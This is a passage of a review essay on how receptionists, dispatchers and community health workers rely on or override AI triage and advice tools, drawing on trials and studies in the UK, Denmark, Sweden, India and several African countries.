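The software would get a perfect score at a practice where staff caught none of its mistakes. Brown and colleagues plan an analysis that uses only clinicians' decisions, which should help if clinicians check more carefully than other staff. This would not solve the problem entirely, because clinicians also leave wrong labels unchanged.

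### The AI TRIAGE IMPACT trial

The AI TRIAGE IMPACT trial aimed to randomly assign at least 20 practices to start using the AI and at least 20 to continue without it for 12 months. The researchers planned not to tell practices that they were in the comparison group, because they expected disappointed customers to stop using Patchs. The main outcome is the share of forms that staff fail to complete on time, which means within 48 hours for urgent forms and 24 hours for emergency forms. This share was about 25% in earlier data, and the researchers hoped to reduce it by at least five percentage points.

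This outcome could improve without seriously ill patients getting help sooner. In the practices with AI, a form counts as urgent if the software flagged it and staff did not change the flag. If the software flags many harmless forms and staff deal with them quickly, the share of late "urgent" forms falls. To check for this, Brown and colleagues plan to repeat the analysis using the software's predictions to define urgency in both groups. A failure to detect improvement would also be hard to interpret, because in their simulations the chance of detecting the hoped-for improvement was 100% if practices were alike but only 21% if they differed widely.

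The researchers planned to run the software on forms from the comparison practices, where staff never see its labels, and compare those labels with what staff decided. This is the most useful part of the design for studying reliance. For example, staff there might disagree with the hidden label on 15% of forms, while staff who can see the label change it on only 5%. If the practices and forms are otherwise similar, seeing the label probably altered the decision on roughly 10% of forms. A clinician would still have to judge a sample of the forms to find out whether that influence was good or bad.

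This method doesn't interrupt staff's work, unlike asking them for a first answer before they see the advice. But it gives an average for a group of practices, so it cannot show what happened on any particular form. The researchers planned to record the role of each person who processed a form, so they could in principle calculate separate figures for receptionists.

Some forms never reach a receptionist's inbox. If the software predicts an emergency, it immediately advises the patient to contact emergency services. If it labels the problem routine, it may offer self-help advice. In either case the patient can then cancel the request, and the form goes to a separate folder that staff can choose to check. If the software has wrongly labelled a serious problem "routine" and the patient accepts the advice, even a careful receptionist may have no chance to correct the error. In their main analysis,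 Brown and colleagues assume that patients who cancel after such a message had no delay in care, but they also plan to repeat the analysis without those patients.

Brown, the chief investigator, is also Spectra Analytics' part-time chief medical officer and a shareholder. The company was to recruit the practices and supply the data, and the University of Manchester was to analyse it. The protocol describes safeguards including an independent steering committee, co-investigators without a conflict of interest and a commitment to publish the results whatever the outcome.

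The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), gives a completion date of 30 April 2026 but lists no results, and no results paper appears to be available yet. A companion study may explain why staff change or keep labels. The Health Research Authority's summary of that study, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence triage*, describes plans to observe and interview staff and patients at seven practices, with up to 25 days of observation at each. It also states that the tool has already been "shown to reduce delays" at a small number of practices, although the protocol says that nobody had yet studied its effect on delays.

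### A second Patchs study

A larger study began in April 2025 and should run until July 2029. It expects to enrol 226,821 patients, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Improving the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Primary Care*. The researchers will build new models using four methods, from simple statistical regression to a large language model, and run the best ones in the background at practices without showing staff the predictions. They will then install these models at practices that already use AI triage and measure how often staff and patients agree.

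If agreement rises once staff can see the predictions, it could mean that the models work better in real practice or that staff are deferring to them. The main outcome is an F1 score, which combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. A high score would be more reassuring if independent clinicians supplied the right answers than if staff supplied them after seeing the model's prediction.

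Patchs now suggests a topic, staff role and consultation type as well as an urgency level. According to a copy of the trial record on the website Syfrah (2025), staff and patients can accept or reject these suggestions, and their responses help to monitor the system's safety and retrain it. Retraining could fix recurring mistakes that receptionists catch, but if they routinely accept a certain kind of mistake, the next version might learn it as correct. Reviewing a random sample of accepted suggestions would reduce that risk.

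### Visiba Triage and agreement with GPs

*Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence vs General Practitioners Decision-Making in Same-Day Appointments Triage* compares another tool, Visiba Triage, with GPs' judgements for 649 patients who asked for a same-day appointment in the first half of 2024. The software and the GPs chose the same urgency level, out of eight, for 83.7% of the patients. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. If this is the standard version of kappa, they would have agreed on about 47% of requests by chance, probably because most requests fell into a few of the levels.

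When the software and the GPs disagreed, the software tended to choose the higher urgency. The GPs did not change any of its non-urgent ratings to emergency. That is encouraging, but 649 patients are too few to rule out a rare and dangerous error. Even if the software had rated all of them non-urgent, finding no such errors would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 200.

The comparison measures the software's performance, not how receptionists would use it. The vendor says that in one deployment receptionists could see the urgency rating immediately. If the study's figures held there, GPs would have rated about one request in six differently, and receptionists would need a way to tell which ones. Most of these differences might be harmless over-triage, but each unnecessary same-day appointment takes a slot from another patient.

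Clinicians can check or ignore a poor AI suggestion more easily than receptionists can, because they are about to speak to the patient. *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, a Swedish interview study, found that health professionals often only glanced at the software's report. Those who read it were mainly interested in the patient's own description, which they used as the basis for the consultation, and one GP said, "I don't rely on it". A receptionist who uses the software's urgency label to decide whether the consultation happens today or next week has much less opportunity to correct a mistake.

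### Evidence still missing from general practice

In a viewpoint article, Alamoudi and three colleagues examined the 22 studies in a recent review of AI triage. Nineteen used data from real patients in hospitals or emergency departments. The other three were about primary care but used invented cases or interviews, so none tested AI triage on real patient data from routine general practice. Two of Alamoudi's co-authors, Brown and Kontopantelis, also work on the first Patchs trial, which would help to fill this gap.

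Such research may exist despite the count. The Visiba study used real requests, and Alamoudi and colleagues themselves mention an Icelandic model for respiratory symptoms in community clinics. But Brown's team also found little such research in an earlier review. Of the 63 papers they found on online consultations in primary care, only one had evaluated AI triage itself, and it dealt only with COVID-19 symptoms.

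None of this research provides an override rate for receptionists. The Patchs records should allow one to be calculated, since they contain the software's prediction, the staff decision and the role of the person who processed the form. Counting changes in each direction separately would be most informative. A receptionist who often raises "routine" to "urgent" but never does the reverse may be catching dangerous mistakes, or may be afraid to leave anyone waiting. Clinicians could review a sample of the changed and unchanged labels to find out which.

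An evaluation by the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe should provide a closer look at how staff use AI triage by the end of January 2027. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to review the literature and the products on sale, interview 25 to 30 patients, professionals and other experts, and hold five workshops on what good AI triage would look like. The researchers will also watch six to eight clinical and administrative staff use different AI tools as the staff talk through what they are doing. Where possible, this will include two sites where NHS England is piloting AI triage.

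Six to eight people are too few to establish how often receptionists accept wrong labels. But watching them could show whether they read the form before or after the label and what they do when they are unsure, which a log cannot record. Shaw and colleagues will also propose a framework for monitoring these tools. Practices could use it to track how often receptionists change a label and whether a clinician agrees.

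## Emergency dispatchers and the Copenhagen cardiac arrest alert

Between September 2018 and December 2019, Copenhagen's ambulance service tested software that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It chose at random whether to show the dispatcher each alert, a kind of experiment that general practice still lacks. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the software detected more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, but that showing dispatchers its alerts did not significantly improve their performance.

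These dispatchers were clinicians, about 70% nurses and 30% paramedics, with six weeks of training in communication, prioritising calls and guiding callers through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). The trial is therefore a comparison case for receptionists and NHS 111 call handlers, not direct evidence about them. Clinicians have better grounds for overruling software, and in Copenhagen they were also allowed to.

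### How the alert worked

Someone in cardiac arrest is unconscious, so someone else has to call, often a frightened relative. The dispatcher has to work out from the caller's description that the heart has stopped, then get chest compressions started. Each minute without help cuts the chance of survival by up to 10%.

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) outlines the system's two machine learning steps. A neural network turned the live call into text, and a classifier then estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from that text. The classifier updated its estimate every second, using everything said so far. If the probability passed a set threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen.

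The alert gave no reason and no level of confidence. According to *To explain or not to explain?* by Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), two of whom were among the system's initiators, the protocol required dispatchers to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. They could then disregard the alert if they thought it was false. If they accepted it, they had to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor.

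### What the trial found

The trial randomized only the 5,242 calls that the model flagged as suspected cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw the alert in 2,581 of these calls. In the other 2,661, the system recorded the alert but did not show it. Blomberg and colleagues then excluded 4,588 calls, mostly because the national registry showed no cardiac arrest, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
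|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time until the model's alert | 1.39 minutes | 1.33 minutes |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised the arrest | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Its planned size assumed a difference of 10 percentage points. Dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5% of the arrests, so even perfect recognition with alerts would have produced a smaller difference than planned. A standard calculation from the published counts gives a plausible range for the alert's effect of about 2 points worse to 7 points better.

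The miss rate in the hidden-alert group also allows a rough estimate of reliance. At that rate, dispatchers in the other group would have missed about 30 of their 318 arrests without the alert, but they missed 22. The alert may therefore have helped them recognize about 8 of the 30 arrests they would otherwise have missed, a relative AI reliance of roughly 27%. The true figure could be as low as zero or more than twice as high.

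The trial gives no corresponding estimate of automation bias. Estimating it would require comparing how dispatchers handled calls that triggered false alerts when they saw the alert and when they did not, and the main analysis excluded those calls. Some dispatchers may have sent an unnecessary emergency response because of an alert, but the table would not show this.

### Why better detection changed so little

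Across the 169,049 calls the model processed, its sensitivity (the share of real cardiac arrests detected) was 85.0%, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. Dispatchers already recognised most of the arrests that the model detected, which limited how much it could improve recognition.

The model detected all 654 cardiac arrests in the trial, and dispatchers across both groups recognised 600 of them. Acting on every alert would have added only the other 54 over 16 months. Hildt also notes that the dispatchers and the model tended to miss the same patients.

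The alert could also save only a little time. It came about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest, and the hidden alert about 22 seconds before. A dispatcher could easily use up those 20 seconds reading the warning and asking again about breathing. In calls where the dispatcher recognised the arrest first, the alert came too late to help.

### Why most alerts were false

Cardiac arrests made up only 0.66% of the calls. The model's specificity, meaning the share of other calls it correctly left alone, was 97.4%. That sounds high, but 2.6% of a very large number of ordinary calls is still a lot of false alerts. These approximate counts follow from the trial's published rates:

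| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives an alert | 944 | 4,366 | 5,310 |
| Model gives no alert | 166 | 163,573 | 163,739 |
| Total | 1,110 | 167,939 | 169,049 |

Only 944 of the 5,310 alerts were right, or 17.8%. This share is the positive predictive value. The dispatchers' own figure was 55.8%, because they raised far fewer false alarms. (The paper counts 5,847 flagged calls in all, somewhat more than this reconstruction.)

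At the same sensitivity, half of the model's alerts would have been right if it had raised false alarms on only about 0.6% of calls that did not involve a cardiac arrest. Its alerts would also have been right more often if the problem it detected were more common. If 6.5% of cases were urgent, as in the earlier Patchs data from general practice, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right in about 69% of its alerts. If a practice used it to flag only rare emergencies, the proportion of correct alerts would again be close to the Copenhagen figure.

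The positive predictive value still makes the alerts look more useful than they were, because an alert matters only when the dispatcher would have decided otherwise. Blomberg and colleagues calculated the effect of obeying every alert, including the hidden ones. Dispatchers would have identified the 54 arrests they missed, but they would also have sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 patients who were not in cardiac arrest and had received a lesser response. That is 28 unnecessary responses for each additional arrest identified, so when dispatcher and software disagreed, the dispatcher was right about 97% of the time.

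### Distrust, fatigue, lateness or sound judgement

Amann and colleagues say dispatchers rarely acted adequately on the alerts, and name lack of trust as a possible cause. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the trial results. Dispatchers recognised 296 of the 318 arrests for which they saw an alert, although nobody knows how many of those they would have recognised anyway. They clearly failed to act on a correct alert only in the other 22.

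Distrust may still explain some of the 22. Four in five alerts were false and the screen showed no explanation for them, so a dispatcher had little reason to trust the software over what they heard on the call. Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, suggest that false alarms may have made dispatchers lose confidence in the system. They also suggest a ceiling effect, since recognition was already high. Blomberg and colleagues thought in hindsight that they should have taught dispatchers more about the alerts.

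Alert fatigue, also called alarm fatigue, is the tendency to respond less to warnings after many false or unimportant ones. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey study, describes how repeated false alerts can desensitise clinicians, and how an accurate tool can seem poor when the condition is rare. Copenhagen's dispatchers saw only about five alerts a day between them, or one in every 65 calls the model processed, so volume alone is an unlikely cause of any fatigue. The proportion of false alerts may have mattered more, especially if dispatchers discovered false alarms at once but seldom learned that they had dismissed a real arrest.

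Late alerts help explain why dispatchers did not recognise cardiac arrests any faster. They are a weaker explanation for the 22 arrests that dispatchers never recognised, because lateness could account for those only if the alert came just as the call was ending.

There is a good case that the dispatchers used sound judgement. They were nearly always right when they disagreed with the software, and unnecessary emergency responses can delay help for other patients. However, acting on every alert would have increased dispatches with lights and sirens by only 2.7%, and an unrecognised cardiac arrest is usually fatal. A service with ambulances to spare might reasonably accept 28 unnecessary responses to identify one more arrest. Dispatchers could also ask again about breathing, which takes fewer resources than an emergency response, but this relies on the same caller, who may describe a dying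 person's gasps as breathing.

Hildt found no empirical study of why dispatchers failed to act on the alerts. Researchers could start with the recordings of the 22 missed arrests. If the dispatcher asked about breathing again and the caller gave a misleading answer, the dispatcher did not simply ignore the alert. If the dispatcher carried on without asking, distrust or fatigue is more likely. To separate those two, they could follow each dispatcher's responses over the 16 months. Fatigue should get worse as false alerts accumulate, while a dispatcher who distrusted the system from the start would ignore alerts in the first week.

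### A Swedish trial in which staff followed the advice

A later trial at two Swedish dispatch centres, where nurses answered the calls, had a different result (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*). It covered situations in which at least two low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. An ambulance dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button. In a random half of these situations, the screen then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses and could send the ambulance to someone else.

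The analysis included 1,245 of these situations. Staff chose the marked patient for the ambulance 80.9% of the time when they could see the recommendation and 54.0% of the time when the system hid it. The recommendation therefore appears to have changed about a quarter of decisions.

The AI recommendation probably made staff slightly better at choosing which patient to send an ambulance to. They chose the sickest patient, judged by vital signs measured later, in 68.3% of situations with the recommendation and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%. The improvement was only just statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data could determine whether it was significant at all.

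Staff would have been more accurate if they had followed every recommendation (72.2% rather than 68.3%). They overrode the model in 19.1% of situations, which implies that their choices in those cases were about 20 percentage points less accurate than the model's. An indicator of the model's confidence did not help them decide when to override, since they followed high-confidence and low-confidence recommendations about equally often, even though the high-confidence ones were right more often.

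Some dispatchers seem to have worked around the trial to get advice. The researchers excluded 350 cases in which the same patient was entered into the comparison again before anyone sent an ambulance, and 200 of these had started in the group without advice. Dispatchers may have been pressing the button again in the hope of a recommendation.

Several differences from Copenhagen could explain this enthusiasm. The Swedish dispatchers asked for advice when they had a choice to make, while the Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation. They were also choosing between patients who had all seemed fairly stable, and without the model they did little better than chance. Following the advice required no extra ambulance, because one was going out anyway. Clinical staff evidently do not reject machine-learned advice as a rule, but the two trials differ in too many ways to show which feature matters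 most.

### AI in emergency call-taking since 2021

The Swedish and Copenhagen trials are the only two randomised trials in a review by Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*. The review covers 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Eleven of these developed a model and tested it on past data, but none of the 11 tested it on independent data from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues rated the Swedish trial at high risk of bias and had some concerns about the Copenhagen one.

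The review includes two further evaluations of cardiac arrest alerts. In one, the software recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. The other, a follow-up by Blomberg's group, found that 17.1% of alerts were right, almost the same as in the trial. The arrests the model missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or language barriers. These probably mislead dispatchers too, which would explain why dispatchers and the model missed many of the same patients.

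Newer tools do more than warn of a single condition. In one study in the review, a small language model, GPT-4o Mini, made the same choice as paramedics about which ambulance request should come first in 76.5% of scenarios. In *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation*, Fotland, Berge and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that suggests questions for the operator to ask, using 22 Norwegian nurses and simulated callers. Ratings of medical quality rose from 6.83 to 7.16 out of 10, but triage accuracy did not change significantly and nurses became worse at establishing where the patient was. The test also favored the software, because the researchers had trained it on the same 15 cases.

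Some services now use AI before a person answers. *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026) reports that an AI agent has handled some of the city's 911 calls, mainly about car accidents, for two years. British services have been more cautious. The Scottish Ambulance Service's *Emergency Call Artificial Intelligence Pilot Trial* trained software from the Danish company Corti on recorded calls but showed call-takers no live alerts. A few English ambulance trusts are testing AI, mainly for transcription, according to The Independent.

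For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 emergency medical technicians and paramedics in the United States, who had mixed views on AI. Nineteen worried about accuracy, 15 about disruption to their work, and nine about relying on AI too much. One paramedic pointed out that they would still be liable if the AI recommended the wrong protocol. Another interviewee predicted that nobody would use a tool again after it lost its connection in the field. The interviewees receive information from dispatchers but are not dispatchers themselves, and most had little experience of AI in emergencies.

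### Call-takers without clinical training

In both randomised trials, clinicians answered the calls, an arrangement that Spangler and colleagues describe as relatively rare. They expect a similarly accurate model to help less-trained staff more, because those staff would make more mistakes without it. That is reasonable, but less-trained staff might also find it harder to reject a false alert. A trial would need to measure both effects to show whether the help outweighs the harm.

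The closest evidence about non-clinical staff comes from a study that did not involve AI. In *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival*, Perera, Birnie and colleagues (2023) interviewed 10 ambulance call-takers in Western Australia about cardiac arrest calls. The call-takers had six weeks of training and eight weeks of supervised work, and they followed a scripted, rule-based protocol. They were confident in the protocol but also relied on careful listening and intuition. One described noticing when something "doesn't sound right". Another spoke of "doing 87 things at once", which suggests that call-takers could leave even a conspicuous alert unread.

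An AI alert would give these call-takers a second source of automated advice, which might contradict the script. Research in Oslo suggests that they would often follow the script. For *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 dispatchers there, all nurses or paramedics. The dispatchers regarded their rule-based protocol as mandatory and, when a patient met its criteria, sent ambulances that they thought unnecessary. Call-takers without clinical training may be even less willing to depart from a compulsory protocol when an optional alert contradicts it. An employer could make the alert compulsory too, but with Copenhagen's accuracy, more than four in five of the resulting emergency responses would go to people who were not in cardiac arrest.

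## Community health workers and AI advice in India and Africa

Community health workers are local people with basic health training who visit homes to give advice, simple treatment and referrals. India has more than a million Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs, according to Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026). These women serve their own villages after two to four weeks of training. They help women arrange hospital births, monitor mothers and children, hand out medicines and contraceptives, and counsel families who are unsure about vaccination or family planning.

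Community health workers are only partly non-clinical, because they provide some care, whereas receptionists only arrange it. But they often lack formal clinical training, and they have to decide who needs a doctor. A receptionist usually has a clinician in the building, while an ASHA, a community health worker in India, may be several kilometres from the nearest health centre with no phone signal.

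### Interviews about an imaginary app

For *It cannot do all of my work* (2021), Okolo, Kamath and colleagues interviewed 21 ASHAs in Uttar Pradesh by telephone in the summer of 2020. Each had first watched a short video in which a health worker points a phone camera at a sick baby and an AI app diagnoses pneumonia. The app was fictional, and the video mentioned that it sometimes made mistakes.

All 21 health workers interviewed said they knew nothing about AI. Seventeen said they would still trust the app, and one reasoned, "The app is a machine, hence it is trustworthy." Only six said they would defer to the app if it contradicted their own diagnosis. Fifteen expected to notice its mistakes, and only one considered that she might miss them. Sehgal and colleagues summarise the study as showing that ASHAs often treated AI as infallible, but the original answers are more mixed.

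Many workers planned to handle mistakes by repeating the scan until the app gave the diagnosis they believed was right, which is also worrying. For example, a worker might think a baby has a cold when the app correctly detects pneumonia. If she takes two more photographs and the third scan finds nothing, she may go home reassured. Her rejection of the correct result would be algorithm aversion, but the app's final record would show that she and the software agreed.

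Okolo and colleagues doubted that workers would challenge the app this often, given how little they knew about AI and how much they admired it. Whether they would is unknown from the interviews, because the workers had never used the app and could only say what they expected to do.

### Explanations that workers misread

In a study by Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, 35 ASHAs used a tablet to photograph a yellow-coloured baby doll. A mock app reported moderate or severe jaundice, then displayed two explanations, simplified from standard methods for showing which parts of an image influenced a model. One highlighted areas of the body in yellow. The other placed yellow and green boxes over three pictures of the baby, labelled by severity.

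Almost all the workers thought the highlighted areas were the parts of the baby that had jaundice, not the parts that had influenced the prediction. Some thought the three pictures showed a baby getting sicker. Every worker knew that jaundice affects the whole body when the researchers asked about it on its own, but they still described some parts as having more jaundice than others when looking at the displays.

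Workers also compared the app to a thermometer or a blood pressure monitor, and one said that "a machine can never be wrong". When the app's explanation conflicted with what they knew, they tended to doubt themselves instead of the app. Workers have to accept most thermometer readings without an explanation to get their work done, but an AI diagnosis is an estimate that can be badly wrong even when the app is working properly.

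Despite their confusion, the workers wanted to keep the explanations, which reinforced their trust in the app. They hoped to learn from the explanations and use them to convince sceptical parents. The dolls were yellow and the app always found jaundice, so the workers never had a false diagnosis to reject. The study therefore does not establish that the explanations caused automation bias.

### The same advice in four voices

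Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) tested wrong advice in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*. In August 2024 they showed 61 ASHAs in Rajasthan pictures of WhatsApp conversations with chatbots. The chatbots gave the same information in four ways: stating it plainly, reporting what most local ASHAs did, telling a story about a fellow ASHA, or citing health department guidelines.

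Each worker judged four pieces of advice, saying whether she would follow each one. Two concerned clear questions, such as when to give a newborn the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. Two concerned ambiguous situations, such as a family that opposes a hospital birth although the mother wants one. About half of the advice was wrong. Wadhwa and colleagues call their measure "trust", but a yes or no to particular advice is closer to reliance. These counts follow from the percentages they published:

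| Style of message | Right advice followed, all cases | Wrong advice followed, clear cases | Wrong advice followed, ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain information | 21 of 25 | 10 of 18 | 8 of 15 |
| What most local ASHAs do | 23 of 29 | 8 of 14 | 12 of 15 |
| Story about a fellow ASHA | 24 of 28 | 18 of 20 | 16 of 16 |
| Health department guidelines | 35 of 39 | 1 of 11 | 1 of 14 |

Workers accepted wrong advice 34 times out of 36 when it came as a story about a colleague, and 2 times out of 25 when it came from the health department. They accepted all of the wrong stories in ambiguous cases and 90% in clear cases, although Sehgal and colleagues describe uncritical acceptance of the stories as a problem of ambiguous cases. Ambiguity seems to have mattered more for messages about what most ASHAs do, where acceptance of wrong advice rose from 57% in clear cases to 80% in ambiguous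 ones. Each group had so few answers that even this rise could be due to chance.

The interviews suggest why the stories were so persuasive. One worker had never heard the false advice that a child who missed the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not have it later. Because a colleague had supposedly given the same advice, she assumed it was a new rule. In clear cases, a friendly message seemed to confirm what the worker already did, and she agreed without stopping to think. The official style had the opposite effect. One worker said, "I slowed down and compared", and found the mistake.

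The department's messages may also have been easier to check. ASHAs learn the official rules in training, so a false claim about those rules should sound odd to them. But a story about a colleague who gave up on a stubborn family could easily be true, even if her example is a poor one to follow. Some workers may have accepted "wrong" advice because it was realistic. One explained that she sometimes can't press a family that is aggressive about its choice.

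The workers preferred the story-telling chatbot in 53 of its 61 comparisons with other styles, and the official one in 11 of its comparisons. They also almost never caught the story-telling chatbot's mistakes, so a developer who chose a style by user preference would probably have chosen the least safe one.

These were single exchanges with no patient waiting, and a real chatbot would give wrong advice much less than half the time. Workers would then come to expect good answers, which might make mistakes harder to notice. The difference between styles is still too large to dismiss, and it could also arise with front-desk software that tells receptionists what their colleagues usually do.

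### ChatGPT and front-line workers in Nigeria

In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers in Lagos to answer 15 questions from women about pregnancy, newborns, contraception and sexually transmitted infections. The extension workers are licensed and have much more training than ASHAs. All participants answered first with their usual resources, such as guidelines and the internet, and then with ChatGPT-3.5.

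Four clinicians, who did not know which answers were written with ChatGPT, rated those answers higher on every measure, including accuracy and safety. The extension workers gained the most overall. Their median scores for completeness and empathy rose from 3 to 4 out of 5, while their median scores for accuracy and safety stayed at 4.

The extension workers were also the least likely to say they had sometimes disagreed with ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, their median answer was 1, compared with 2.5 for both doctors and nurses. They may have lacked the knowledge to spot its mistakes, or they may have had less reason to object because it improved their answers more. The researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice, so their results do not show which explanation is right.

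Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The answers written with ChatGPT were also 60% longer, which could have raised their completeness scores. Most participants pasted in the question, and there were no answers from ChatGPT alone for comparison, so it is unclear whether the workers added anything to its output or merely passed it on.

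ChatGPT-3.5 was already old when the researchers collected the answers in March 2024, and the study did not appear until November 2026. Newer models would probably give better answers, but their remaining errors might be harder to recognise.

### Rwanda's test of models without users

Rwandan community health workers already follow a rule-based decision tree, on paper or in a phone app. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) planned to compare the workers' decisions with those of GPT-4. About 100 workers would record 800 consultations, which software would transcribe and translate into English. GPT-4 would then decide whether each patient needed a referral, and panels of Rwandan doctors would judge its decisions and the workers'.

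The workers would never see the model's output. This protects patients and lets the researchers measure what each would decide alone, but not how much the workers would rely on the model. The researchers expected results in late 2025 but do not appear to have published them yet.

An earlier comparison suggests that the model could do well. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rwandan community health workers wrote descriptions of typical cases, and local clinicians and language models answered them. Menon and colleagues report that GPT-4o was 91.2% accurate in this work and Meditron-70B, a medical model, was 79.7% accurate. They estimated that general practitioners were right in 73.3% of cases. The models may do worse in the new study because recorded conversations that software has transcribed and translated are messier than written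 cases.

### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied routine care at 16 Kenyan clinics staffed mainly by clinical officers, who are not doctors but are trained and licensed to diagnose and prescribe. Clinicians could press a button in the patient's record to get advice from GPT-4o, and did so in 46.8% of consultations between July and September 2024.

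Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 of these records and found a harmful recommendation in 115. In 67 of those, the recommendation appeared fully or partly in the clinician's final notes. The clinicians' own first notes raised safety concerns far more often, in 547 records. The advice helped reduce a risk in 118 records, but in 362 others the clinician kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice and 22% of the helpful advice.

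The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that clinicians preferred bad advice to good. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. If the clinician then left the notes alone, the harmful recommendation would appear in the final version without having changed anyone's mind. Helpful advice counted as followed only if the clinician changed something, which takes effort.

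If, for example, the clinician had written down the harmful plan before pressing the button in 40 of the 67 records, only the other 27 could be cases of automation bias. The clinics saved both the notes sent to the model and the final notes, so researchers could check all 67 records for this.

The evaluation had no comparison group of similar consultations without AI, so it could not show whether the tool made care safer or more dangerous. Nobody knows how many harmful plans these clinicians would have written on their own. They may have used the tool for their hardest cases, or may have already decided on a change that they had not yet typed. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the 115 recommendations, and a controlled trial was under way when the paper appeared.

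In the evaluation, busy clinicians often left good advice unused, making no change attributable to the tool in 62% of the records. ASHAs said they would follow 85% of the correct advice they saw, but they only had to say yes, while a clinical officer had to rewrite a treatment plan.

### Training, hierarchy or nobody else to ask

Limited training may explain some of the deference, because people who know less have fewer grounds for objecting, and the Nigerian survey is consistent with this. But the workers in Rajasthan all had similar training, and their acceptance of wrong advice ranged from 8% to 94% depending on who seemed to be giving it. Many accepted the wrong story even though they knew the answers to the clear questions. Training may determine whether a worker can catch a mistake, but it does not ensure that she looks for one.

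ASHAs rejected nearly all of the health department's wrong messages, so hierarchy did not lead directly to deference. Hierarchy probably matters indirectly, by making it unpleasant to ask a human. After one ASHA typed 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100, her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues, and she stopped asking about her mistakes. *ASHABot* (2024), a field study of a chatbot for these workers, also found that they asked the chatbot questions they hesitated to ask supervisors and treated its answers as authoritative.

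Having no one else to ask seems the most convincing explanation for why a worker relies on a chatbot when she is unsure. ASHAs usually turn first to another ASHA, but a new worker in a remote village may meet her colleagues only once a month. A chatbot presented as passing on a colleague's experience gives her a substitute. This explanation is weaker for clear cases, where the worker already had an answer and seems to have set it aside because of the chatbot's friendly voice.

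None of these studies varied whether workers could get advice from a person. Researchers could give half of a group of ASHAs a phone number that always reaches a nurse, then show everyone the same mixture of right and wrong AI advice. If workers with the number still accepted the wrong advice without calling, isolation would not be the main cause of their errors.

### When deference may be the better choice

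A worker who follows every recommendation may still serve her patients better than one who relies on her own judgement. If she made 1,000 referral decisions, she might get 733 right alone, the rate estimated for Rwandan general practitioners, while the model might get 912 right, the rate for GPT-4o. Following the model every time would then give her 179 more correct decisions. She would also make 88 commission errors, including some in cases she would have judged correctly herself. Training her to be more sceptical would help only if most of the recommendations she learned to reject were among the 88 wrong ones.

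The real gain could be larger, since a worker with a few weeks of training may be right less often than a doctor. But if a few of the model's 88 errors were missed emergencies, the harm could outweigh the gain.

As a third choice, she could accept the model's advice to refer a patient but seek another opinion when it advises against referral and she is still worried. Ten of the ASHAs Okolo and colleagues interviewed said they would go straight to the hospital if the app failed and a child seemed seriously ill. Seeking another opinion in these cases would mean more wasted journeys, which are expensive for poor families, but it would guard against the most dangerous errors.

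The case for deferring to the software is weaker at a reception desk, where a receptionist who doubts a "routine" label can often ask a nurse or doctor within minutes. The software then has to be compared with that clinician's judgement as well as the receptionist's own. The case is stronger if clinicians are too busy to answer or if staff have learned not to bother them.

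## Experiments on wrong advice and the user's level of expertise

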